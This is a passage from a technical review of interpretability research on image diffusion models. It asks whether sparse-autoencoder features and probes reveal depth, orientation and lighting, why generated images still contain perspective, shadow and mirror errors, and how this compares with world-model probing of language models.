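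Yeung and colleagues tested whether these features could show when a caption had changed. They switched the caption partway through sampling, for example from a cat to a tiger, and used the five features that changed most to estimate when the switch had happened. The estimates were right 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The autoencoder trained on the original activations did no better than chance. In principle, the method could show when a picture's depth enters the activations, but Yeung and colleagues didn't look for depth, and the bottleneck performed worst of the low-resolution layers in Chen and colleagues' depth tests.

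In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single set of 10,240 features across all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion XL and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues had studied. A small low-rank correction for each block brings its activations into a common form, and further terms adjust for the noise level. This let Lei and Yao follow a concept such as "train" or "horse" from block to block. As sampling progressed, the share of the concept's activity in down.2.1 generally fell, while the shares in the bottleneck and up.0.1 rose.

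Lei and Yao found that removing a concept's features sometimes changed an object's identity but not its position. When they removed "horse", a person could appear with much the same outline. They think this happens because the coarse layout forms early and persists. If so, the removed features contain less information about layout than about identity, but the evidence is a set of examples.

### Drawing what activates a feature

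Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most, or by adding it during sampling and seeing what changes. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) instead construct a picture that strongly activates the feature. They add noise at a chosen level to a clean latent and pass it through the denoiser up to the layer they are studying. They then use gradients to update the clean latent so that the feature becomes more active. After 100 such updates, the VAE decodes the latent into a picture.

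The model was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and the layer studied was again in the second decoder block. Optimising one raw channel of the activations produced a jumble of eyes, paws and fur. Many autoencoder features gave clearer results. Feature 10,331 produced a human figure at two of the three noise levels tested, and feature 9,984 consistently produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right.

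The training pictures that activated feature 9,984 most strongly shared a diagonal arrangement but no object or texture. An object detector could not have labeled such a feature, so this method can find features that Tinaz and colleagues' labels would miss. It is unclear whether the feature represents a slant on the picture plane or something in the scene, such as a road receding into the distance. Comparing the feature's activation on a flat diagonal stripe and on a road with the same outline would help to distinguish the two.

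The starting point also influences the result. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start from a picture that Stable Diffusion generated while they were strengthening the feature. Without it, every visualisation they tried during calibration collapsed into noise. Strengthening feature 9,984 during sampling already produced grey-beige strokes, so the strokes in the optimised picture are not independent evidence. Optimisation also pushed the feature to strengths of about 7 to 10.6, while its usual maximum is 3 to 4. The common diagonal in the training pictures is therefore stronger evidence. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the results by eye because, they say, there is no accepted measure of whether a person can interpret such a picture.

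### Depth, orientation and light

The table shows how each group chose or named its features and how close the results came to scene geometry or lighting.

| Study | Basis for choosing or naming features | Closest result to geometry or lighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Overlap with outlined objects | Position of objects in the picture |
| Surkov and colleagues | Captions from a vision-language model for one block, inspection for the rest | Illumination and shadow |
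| Kim and colleagues | Photographs with the highest activation | Position of the animal in the frame |
| Huang and colleagues | Similarity to pictures of a chosen concept | "Far", "near" and "shadow" |
| Yeung and colleagues | When the feature changes | None reported |
| Lei and Yao | Captions with and without a concept | Lighting as part of a style |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Pictures optimised to activate the feature | Diagonal composition |

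None of these studies identifies a feature for surface orientation. Huang and colleagues changed the orientation of a building by replacing all of its features, which doesn't show that any single feature represents orientation.

Huang and colleagues' "far" and "near" features are the best candidates for depth, and they form the pair we would expect if an autoencoder had split a single depth direction in two. However, Huang and colleagues looked for them deliberately. For each concept, they collected 1,000 pictures that contained it, averaged the features, and searched for positions with similar features. They show examples but don't compare them with depth maps. A "far" feature could respond to haze, fine texture or the upper part of the frame. Comparing its strength with measured depth among positions at the same height in the frame would rule out the last explanation.

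Surkov and colleagues found their lighting features in one case study, a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Among the nine most active features in up.0.1, they identified one for illumination, two for shadow and three for glowing lights in the background. Strengthening the illumination feature brightened the picture and weakening it added shadow, while one of the shadow features had the opposite effect.

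These edits show that the features affect how bright the picture looks, but a feature for brightness alone could have the same effect, so the edits don't show that the features separate lighting from surface colour. The effects of up.0.1 features were also mostly local, whereas changing a real lamp would alter the look of every surface its light reaches. The features appear in the block that handles colour and texture, so they may describe how shadows look without representing where the light comes from.

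Lei and Yao's experiments suggest another reason lighting features might be hard to find. They had trouble removing a "cyberpunk" style, whose neon light and reflections extend over the whole street. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened the styles they tested but generally didn't remove them. Their selection method also discards any feature that is active more than 90% of the time, so that generic features don't dominate. This cutoff could easily exclude a feature for depth or overall illumination.

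### How much depends on the autoencoder

Yeung and colleagues show that two autoencoders with the same design and sparsity can produce very different features from the same activations. The one trained on remainders explained 31% of the variance in the remainders and 47% in the original activations. The one trained on the original activations explained 18% and 58%, respectively. They conclude that researchers should choose the training target to suit their question, and that reconstruction accuracy alone can't show which set of features is more interpretable. They do not establish what the features mean or whether the model uses them.

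Reconstruction quality also depends on how many features are active. Huang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of up to 0.97 between the original and rebuilt activations, and the denoiser's loss stayed close to normal when they substituted the rebuilt ones. But their main comparison uses 16 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation, with a sparsity of 5%. If this means that 5% of the features are active, there are 0.8 active features per number. Surkov and colleagues use 10 active features for 1,280 numbers, or about 0.008 per number. A close reconstruction is much easier with a hundred times as many active features per number, and it is weaker evidence that each feature has a simple meaning.

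Even with a fixed autoencoder, the features chosen for a concept can vary with the starting noise. When Lei and Yao repeated their selection with different noise, the overlap between the two sets was 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten, so they averaged over several starting noises. Surkov and colleagues found that features learned from one-step SDXL Turbo also worked in its four-step mode and in the original Stable Diffusion XL, so the features are less likely to be quirks of one sampling procedure. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start might still divide the same activations differently.

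Tinaz and colleagues found some features that were active in a fixed corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these features to reduce its error when it can't find k meaningful concepts. The features could plausibly encode position instead, since Surkov and colleagues could read the row and column from SDXL Turbo's activations with at least 95% accuracy.

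Labels assigned after training are another source of error. Tinaz and colleagues avoided labels from language models because these models make mistakes about spatial relations and the number of objects. Their replacement method works only with objects, so it would probably name a distance feature after the hills or buildings where it was most active. Surkov and colleagues used a vision-language model, GPT-4o, and checked each label by generating pictures from the 100 captions closest to it. The labeled feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones, so the labels were informative but often too broad or slightly wrong. This check covered only the down.2.1 block. GPT-4o's labels for the other blocks, including the one with the lighting features, were not good enough to use.

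Finally, the autoencoders' reconstructions leave out much of the activation. Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders explained between 36% and 78% of the variance, and Lei and Yao's explained about 60%. Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues both keep this loss from damaging their edits by adding feature directions to the original activations instead of using the reconstructed ones. But this doesn't help with finding features. A linear probe can read depth from a direction that accounts for a tiny part of the variance, and leaving out such a direction barely increases an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

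A depth probe could show whether that has happened. If w is the vector of weights of a probe fitted to the original activations, its reading from a rebuilt activation is

w · â = w · b + Σ_j s_j (w · f_j)

where f_j is the direction of feature j and s_j is its strength. If this reading were much less accurate than the reading from a, the autoencoder would have lost the depth information. If it were equally accurate, the sum would show exactly how much each feature contributes. A few features that tracked distance across many kinds of scene would suggest that the network encodes depth separately from the objects in the picture. If the sum instead depended on thousands of features for things such as sky, hills and tabletops, the probe might be getting much of its depth map from the usual distances of familiar objects.

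## Geometric and lighting errors in finished images

If a denoiser computed a scene's exact geometry and lighting and used them to generate an image, the image would have correct perspective and consistent shadows. Errors in finished images are therefore evidence against an exact internal model of the scene, though not against a rough one. Correct images are weaker evidence for an internal model, because a network could learn from street photographs that rooflines tend to slope towards the middle without representing the scene's geometry.

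### Vanishing points, shadows and reflections

A pinhole camera with focal length f puts the scene point (X, Y, Z) at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture, where Z is the distance in front of the camera. A straight line consists of the points O + s · D, where O is a starting point and D a direction. As s grows, the position in the picture approaches

(f · D_x / D_z, f · D_y / D_z)

The vanishing point doesn't depend on O, so all lines with the same direction share one, wherever they start. With f = 1, a kerb and a gutter that both run in the direction (1, 0, 2) have their vanishing point at (0.5, 0). The one exception is lines with the same direction that are parallel to the camera's sensor, which stay parallel in the picture (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints*).

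Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that a point on an object, its shadow and the light source lie on one straight line. A camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines straight, so lines drawn in the image through matching points on objects and shadows must all meet at the position of the light, which may be outside the frame. With several lamps, each set of shadows has its own meeting point. A similar rule applies to mirrors. The lines that join points to their reflections are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they are parallel and share a vanishing point.

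Shadows cast by the sun can point in different directions in the same picture. If the sun is behind the photographer, shadows on level ground converge towards a vanishing point, so those on the left lean right and those on the right lean left. This makes judging shadows by eye risky, and Farid notes that people are not very sensitive to inconsistent ones. It is safer to draw lines from points on the shadows to the matching points on the objects, but when the lines are nearly parallel, a small mistake in matching the points moves their intersection a long way.

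### Classifiers that receive only geometry

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues ran the best-known test of these rules in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023, revised 2024). They captioned hundreds of thousands of photographs of rooms and streets, then generated new images from the captions, mainly with Kandinsky 3. They also used Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

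Generated pictures can have telltale textures unrelated to geometry. To reduce the influence of these textures, the researchers first trained an ordinary image classifier on the pixels to separate photographs from generated pictures. It was right on 97% of indoor scenes. They then built two hard test sets, one of pictures on which this classifier did no better than chance and one of pictures it got wrong. Of 315,000 generated indoor pictures, about 19,600 (6%) were in these sets.

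Three further classifiers used geometric information instead of pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight line segments in the picture, and the third a perspective field, which is another network's estimate of how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and the vertical. Across all the test sets, their AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. On the sets where the pixel classifier was at chance, the line-segment classifier did best on indoor scenes, with an AUC of 0.82, and the perspective-field classifier did best on outdoor scenes, with 0.84.

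These results show that the generated pictures as a group differ geometrically from photographs, but not that any particular picture breaks a rule. A generator that preferred unusual camera angles could draw every line correctly and still be easy to detect. This is a real concern in Sarkar and colleagues' data, because the distribution of estimated camera tilt differed clearly between generated and real pictures. Simple statistics, such as the number and average length of the line segments or the number of shadows, gave AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75 without any check on whether lines converge.

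The results for DeepFloyd IF support the same conclusion. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures worked on every other generator except DeepFloyd IF. Classifiers trained on DeepFloyd's pictures could detect them but transferred poorly to other generators. A classifier that had learned the rule about vanishing points should work on any generator that breaks it, so at least some of what these classifiers learned was probably specific to particular generators.

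To show that the classifiers respond to real errors, Sarkar and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the score. Many of the highlighted places do look wrong, such as a coffee table whose shadow falls the wrong way. The researchers describe some of the other highlighted errors as plausible but hard to confirm. In one street scene, they count it as an error that pedestrians on the left and right cast shadows in different directions, although a single sun can produce such shadows.

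A better test of a detector changes one thing at a time. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) uses image pairs in which, for example, only the direction of a shadow changes while the shading and the rest of the lighting stay fixed. A detector might still respond to the edge of the transferred shadow instead of the shadow's direction.

All the generators that Sarkar and colleagues tested date from 2023, so their AUCs are now mainly of historical interest.

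### Vanishing points in later models

*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) measured vanishing-point errors in generated pictures of buildings along streets. The researchers marked where the parallel edges should meet in each picture, then measured the angle between that point and the nearest vanishing point found by a detector. They also built a repair tool that lets a user draw the correct outline of a building. An add-on network for Stable Diffusion 2.1 then repaints the strip between the old and new outlines.

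| Generator | Pictures | Within 3° before repair | Within 10° before repair | Within 3° after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 250 | 61.0% | 90.8% | 73.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50 | 70.0% | 98.0% | 77.2% |
| PixArt-α | 50 | 76.0% | 94.0% | 88.6% |

The researchers chose these pictures because they contained errors, so the table can't show how often the generators get perspective wrong. Even in these pictures, a vanishing point was usually close to the right place. Typically, all but one or two of a building's edges converge properly. The measure understates such faults because it uses the detected point that fits best and ignores stray edges.

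Any such test is also limited because, as Okumura and colleagues point out, a single picture can't determine which edges are parallel in the scene. A roofline that misses the vanishing point could correctly depict a crooked roof, so calling it an error assumes that the building is ordinary.

In the 3° test, 70% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures passed even though they were picked for their faults, so PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), an article about Farid's methods, goes too far in stating generally that AI-generated photos lack coherent vanishing points. Farid wrote that it might be only a matter of time before generators learned full perspective consistency. Nobody appears to have published a comparable vanishing-point test of the generators released in 2026, so it is unclear how much closer they have come.

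### Shadows in 2026

More recently, Morita and colleagues removed an object's shadow from each of 458 photographs and had four image-editing models put one back, without telling them where it should fall. A vision-language model classified each new shadow as pointing left, down or right. The direction was correct in 79.7% of scenes for FLUX.1 Kontext, 79.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Image, 73.4% for gpt-image-2 and 61.0% for OmniGen2, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

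These scores understate the editors' ability, because the same vision-language model was right only 86.8% of the time on shadows from the original photographs. The 85.9% mentioned earlier for FLUX.1 Kontext comes from human annotators. People who inferred the direction from the photographs without shadows scored 85.7%, so the best editor is roughly as good as a person at this.

The task is easy, however, because the rest of the photograph is real and its lighting is already consistent, whereas a generator starting from noise has to make all the shadows consistent with each other. The three directions are also so broad that a shadow could be tens of degrees off and still count as correct. Morita and colleagues caution that a coarse direction is not the same as a recovered light source.

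Broader benchmarks add little on this point. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) covers gravity, reflections, shadow direction and stability with a single question, so its score can't show which of them a generator got wrong. Benchmarks that use a vision-language model as the judge are also limited by how poorly these models judge shadows. Morita and colleagues showed such models pairs of pictures, one correct and one with the object and its shadow mirrored, and asked which was physically right. Open models averaged 51.4%, barely above guessing, while the best proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63.0% and people scored 90.9%.

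### Reflections in 2026

Mirrors remain difficult for image generators. In *Fill My Mirror*, Basson, Vainer and colleagues (2026) blanked out the mirror in pictures of rooms and had generators fill it in. They scored the whole mirror and, separately, the part that reflects things visible elsewhere in the picture. The second score is more informative, because many different reflections would be acceptable in the rest of the mirror. For comparison, they built a method that estimates the room's geometry, projects the visible objects into the mirror and uses FLUX.1 Fill to complete the gaps.

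On that part of the mirror in computer-rendered rooms, FLUX.1 Fill alone had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.87. The geometric method reached 16.35 with estimated geometry and 21.92 with the true geometry. The 21.92 result has about a fifth of the squared error of FLUX.1 Fill alone, so the visible room contains a lot of information about the reflection that FLUX.1 Fill doesn't use. On 50 real photographs, with only estimated geometry available, the geometric method's lead was much smaller, at 14.64 to 13.72. A pixel-by-pixel score penalizes a slightly shifted reflection almost as heavily as an absurd one, so these numbers don't measure the share of mirrors that a viewer would call wrong.

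Filling in a given mirror's reflection is harder than generating a picture that happens to contain a mirror because, as Basson and colleagues note, a generator starting from scratch can produce an arrangement whose reflection is simple. Small errors in angle also matter more for mirrors than for shadows. Turning a mirror by 5° turns the reflected rays by up to 10°, which can bring quite different objects into view.

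Some generators seem to rely on a two-dimensional shortcut to draw reflections. *Reflection Generation for Composite Image Using Diffusion Model* (April 2026) found that FLUX Kontext and Qwen's image editor often copied the object and turned it upside down. This is nearly right for a distant boat on calm water but wrong for a cup on a polished table seen from above, where the reflection should show less of the top and more of the underside. *MirrorWorld* (2026) tests a similar shortcut for upright mirrors in video, flipping the visible pixels across the mirror's centre. On average, this supplied content for only 16% of the mirror's pixels, and those rarely matched the true view.

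*OmniPhys* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 generators on 1,551 prompts based on school physics. Even the best ones scored near zero on reflection of light. The scoring was strict, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reflections are worse than the mirror results suggest. A vision-language model judged each picture, which had to pass every question about it and match every description. The model's judgments matched people's on 80% of 200 pictures from FLUX.1-dev. But FLUX.1-dev scored only 0.111 overall, so failing every picture might have matched people's judgments about as often. The result is good evidence that generators do poorly on such prompts, but we can't infer much from it about how bad their reflections are.

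Current generators can thus usually get the broad direction of a shadow right, but often fail at mirrors, which require more exact geometry.

### Why probes succeed when pictures are wrong

One explanation is that the representation is coarse. In a picture 512 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, an error of 3° near the centre is about 23 pixels. In the layers where Chen and colleagues found depth easiest to read, each position covers 32 pixels. A map at that resolution can separate a bed from a wall without fixing the line of a ceiling. (Resolution alone doesn't settle the matter, since the 1,280 numbers at each position could encode an edge's place and slope within it.)

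The probe scores support this explanation. El Banani and colleagues' probe recovered surface normals in rooms from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an average error of 24.7°. Yet 61% of the faulty street pictures from the same model had a vanishing point within 3° of the right place. The two tests use different scenes, and some of the 24.7° is surely the probe's own error. But an error that size is good only compared with other networks, and it is far larger than a straight row of windows allows. A model can therefore score well on the probe and still produce crooked windows.

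Another possible explanation is that the model represents the geometry accurately but makes little use of it. Training only weakly penalizes small perspective errors. A roof edge 30 positions long covers less than 1% of a 64 × 64 latent, so misplacing it slightly adds little to the squared error. Okumura and colleagues added an explicit penalty for misaligned edges when training their add-on network, which raised the share of pictures within 3° from 67.8% to 73.1%. An earlier penalty by Upadhyay and colleagues left the share at 67.7% in the same test, although people had preferred the pictures from their own model about 70% of the time. Both results concern how well a network follows geometry supplied from outside, so they are indirect evidence about geometry it has computed itself. Video models fit this explanation better, because their activations register implausible physics but they still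 generate it.

Sarkar and colleagues think current generators can't coordinate the whole picture precisely enough to produce correct perspective and shadows without changes to their design. Self-attention already connects distant positions, so the difficulty would have to be imprecise coordination rather than a missing connection.

A third possibility is that the geometry is right early on and the late steps or the VAE spoil it. Basson and colleagues' method provides some evidence against this for mirrors. It imposes the projected reflection down to noise level 625 of 1,000. Below that, their formula gives the constraint a weight of at most 0.2%, so FLUX.1 Fill can repaint the whole mirror almost without restriction. The researchers chose this setting because the results stayed within half a point of the best score on their validation scenes. When they released the constraint earlier, above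 level 750, the reflection was more likely to depart from the projected geometry. FLUX.1 Fill therefore mostly keeps a correct reflection once the latent contains one, and its errors must largely arise in the early steps.

The VAE is unlikely to cause large errors. A shadow that falls the wrong way can be hundreds of pixels long, while the VAE mainly fills in detail within small blocks. Okumura and colleagues' repaired pictures also came out of a VAE, yet their perspective was better than before. The VAE could matter more for slight bends in thin lines. A simple test is to encode and decode real photographs of buildings, then check whether their edges still converge.

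Finally, the probes may overstate what the activations contain. Part of a depth score can come from the typical layout of a photograph. The labels also come from a depth estimator such as MiDaS, which will produce a smooth, plausible map even for a room whose ceiling lines don't converge. A probe that matches this map scores well despite the error in the picture. Similarly, a shading map can match its label even when two of its shadows imply different positions for the sun.

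Pictures with known faults could help separate these explanations. Suppose one roofline in a generated street misses the vanishing point, and a probe for wall direction is accurate enough to detect the difference. If the direction decoded from the activations along that roofline matched the rest of the building, the model would have represented the wall correctly but drawn it incorrectly. A match with the crooked line would mean that the representation itself was wrong at that place.

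## Comparison with probing studies of language models

Most methods for probing image generators come from research on language models, where the debate about surface statistics and world models began. Some researchers have also worked in both fields, including Viégas and Wattenberg, who studied a language model trained on a board game before probing Stable Diffusion with Chen.

Language-model researchers can use a program to compute the exact position on a game board or the exact location of a taxi, but image researchers usually have no equivalent. When a language model makes mistakes, researchers can therefore check whether its internal representation is wrong or whether the representation is accurate but the model uses it badly. We don't yet know which of these explains the crooked rooflines in generated street scenes.

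### A board inside a language model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, learns to predict a legal next move from only a list of previous moves, such as C4 or E3, without the rules or a picture of the board.

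Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

For each of the 64 squares, they fitted a probe to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the trained network's best layer, but their error on the random network never fell below 25.4%. The probe's hidden layer alone therefore can't explain the low error. Kim and colleagues didn't test their nonlinear depth reader on a network with random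 weights.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations with the gradient method that Chen and colleagues later used on images. Each edit changed the state that the probe decoded for one square, and they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

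These edits covered five successive layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the square's original state, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. A similar effect may explain why objects in Stable Diffusion moved only part of the way to their targets.

### From nonlinear to linear

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can recover the board from the same trained network if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the result in a separately trained model and found that a linear probe succeeded even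 in a one-layer model.

Simple arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m · p

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read m or p, but it can't multiply them. A linear probe for shading would face the same problem, even in a network with perfect linear codes for surface normals and light direction.

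The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the gradient method had.

The move from Kim and colleagues' nonlinear depth reader to Chen and colleagues' linear probes only loosely parallels the Othello work. In Othello only the labels changed, so it is clear why the earlier linear probes failed. The two depth studies used different generators, and neither shows that a linear probe would have failed on the earlier generators.

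The choice of label may still matter for depth. Chen and colleagues' labels are proportional to inverse distance, so objects at 1, 2 and 4 metres have values in the ratio 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A weighted sum of activations that gives inverse distance exactly can't also give distance exactly. Nanda and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One can say that it represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, depending on which quantity one treats as natural. For lighting, a probe might recover the light's direction relative to the camera but not relative to the room.

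Othello-GPT doesn't always depend on a complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when more of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board still worked then, with 0.112 errors compared to 1.988. A successful edit therefore shows that a model can use a representation, but the model may have other ways to reach the same output. In an image generator, the caption could determine part of the layout even if the encoded depth map also affects it.

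### Places, dates and held-out countries

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed general language models from the Llama-2 family in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave the models the names of places, people, works and events, then fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations at each name's last token. The table shows R², the share of the variance the probe explains, for the 70-billion-parameter model.

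| Names | Property | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
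| News headlines | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helped, which is good evidence that a linear probe could already recover most of the available information. Nobody has made the same comparison for depth in Stable Diffusion.

However, a high R² doesn't prove that the model has a map. If its activations encoded only the country each place is in, a probe could still score highly by giving each country's direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude. It would predict about the same latitude for every French town, and it would have learned the geography from its labels. Similarly, a depth probe could use features for sky, hills and tabletops and learn the typical depth of each from its labels.

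Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location, and note that a hierarchy of region features could produce the same pattern.

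The equivalent for depth would be, for example, to fit a probe to pictures without vehicles and test it on pictures of cars and buses. The closest existing experiment is Ding's test with new camera positions, in which the probes did much worse with household objects than with spheres.

Gurnee and Tegmark also fixed the activity of a single neuron that correlated with release dates, which changed the decade that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted for a work in every example they show. But their study is mostly about stored facts, while a depth probe tests for the state of one particular scene. The Othello work is a closer comparison in that respect, because the board changes with every game and the model has to infer it from the moves.

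### An order across layers

BERT, an older language model, learns to fill in missing words and reads the whole sentence at once. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked at which layers it encodes different properties of a sentence. For each property, they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured the gain from the added layer:

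gain(ℓ) = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

In BERT's layers, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software processed text in roughly this order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, but the information for each task was spread over several layers.

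The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled "Toronto" as a city. Once they identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to a sports team. Easy cases also distort the averages. In the larger BERT model, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but a classifier with access to every layer gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that many examples are easy to guess from shallow cues, while the hard ones need later layers.

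Chen and colleagues suggest that diffusion models might similarly repeat the standard steps of computer graphics, in which software first sets out the shapes and then computes their appearance. Hong and colleagues' results for Wan 2.1 partly fit this idea, since depth and normals were most readable before the last block, while colour prediction kept improving in deeper blocks.

The order in which properties become decodable across sampling steps is weaker evidence, because noise alone makes broad shapes recoverable before detail. A fair comparison with BERT would look across layers at a fixed sampling step. Tenney and colleagues' cumulative method would also help, since it separates the information a layer adds from the information it carries over from earlier layers.

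### Right turns and a wrong map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can pass the usual tests and still behave as if it had an incoherent map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Each ride began with an origin and a destination, and the model had to predict the next turn. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

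Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board, because many different positions allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and chooses a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested whether a model treats two partial routes as equivalent when both have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The last column of the table gives the score on this "compression" test, where 1 is perfect.

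| Training rides | Top prediction is legal | Linear probe finds current intersection | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

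The models also performed poorly on detours. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the model trained on shortest paths, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%.

The image counterpart is a street scene in which every window and strip of wall looks plausible but the rooflines don't meet at a common vanishing point. The training objective resembles the next-turn test because it sums errors over many small parts of the latent and gives little weight to whether distant parts agree.

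A follow-up by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), studied a model that predicts planetary orbits. Their "inductive bias probe" tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. The model's trajectories were accurate, but its predictions of force implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. Erel and colleagues trained a lighting adapter on boxes and spheres, then used it to relight portraits. This is a rough equivalent for images, although they didn't check whether the adapter's predicted light obeyed any physical law.

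### A good map that fails in use

A reanalysis complicates the taxi result. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model trained on random walks and found that its activations encode a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time.

To test whether the model uses this position, they represented each intersection by a vector u, its average activation minus the overall average. They then moved the taxi's encoded position from its real intersection X to another intersection T:

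h′ = h + 1.5 · u_T − 1.5 · u_X

Here h is the activation at the latest move. Both intersections are one move from the destination, but reaching it requires a different move from each. After the edit, the model chose the right move for T in 93.0% of 200 test cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it in 8.0% of cases when the edit used the vectors of random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the model's illegal turns to overlap between these vectors. The model has 4,516 of them in a small part of its activation space, so activating one also partly activates others. When a route is already long but still far from its destination, which is very rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. When the researchers reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of routes without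 an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so much of the compression failure remained.

The models trained on shortest paths did have poor maps. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the same 90% test in one model and 17.1% in the other, although Vafa and colleagues' probes had identified the current intersection over 90% of the time in both. The methods differ, but an average over rides may also give the most weight to busy intersections and hide failures at quiet ones. An average depth error could similarly hide failures in unusual scenes.

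The training objective can affect the street map a model implies, even when the usual test shows no difference. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models trained with different objectives all scored 100% on legal turns, but the one also trained to predict its own next internal state implied a map more consistent with the real streets.

Bad outputs can't show whether a model's internal representation of a scene is also bad. For perspective, Beckmann and colleagues' reinforcement test could help answer this. Applied to an image with a crooked roofline, the test would strengthen the activations that encode the correct wall direction along that line during sampling. If the roofline straightened, that would show that the model can use accurate geometry but that its original signal was too weak. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the encoded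 direction might be too coarse or later steps might undo the edit.

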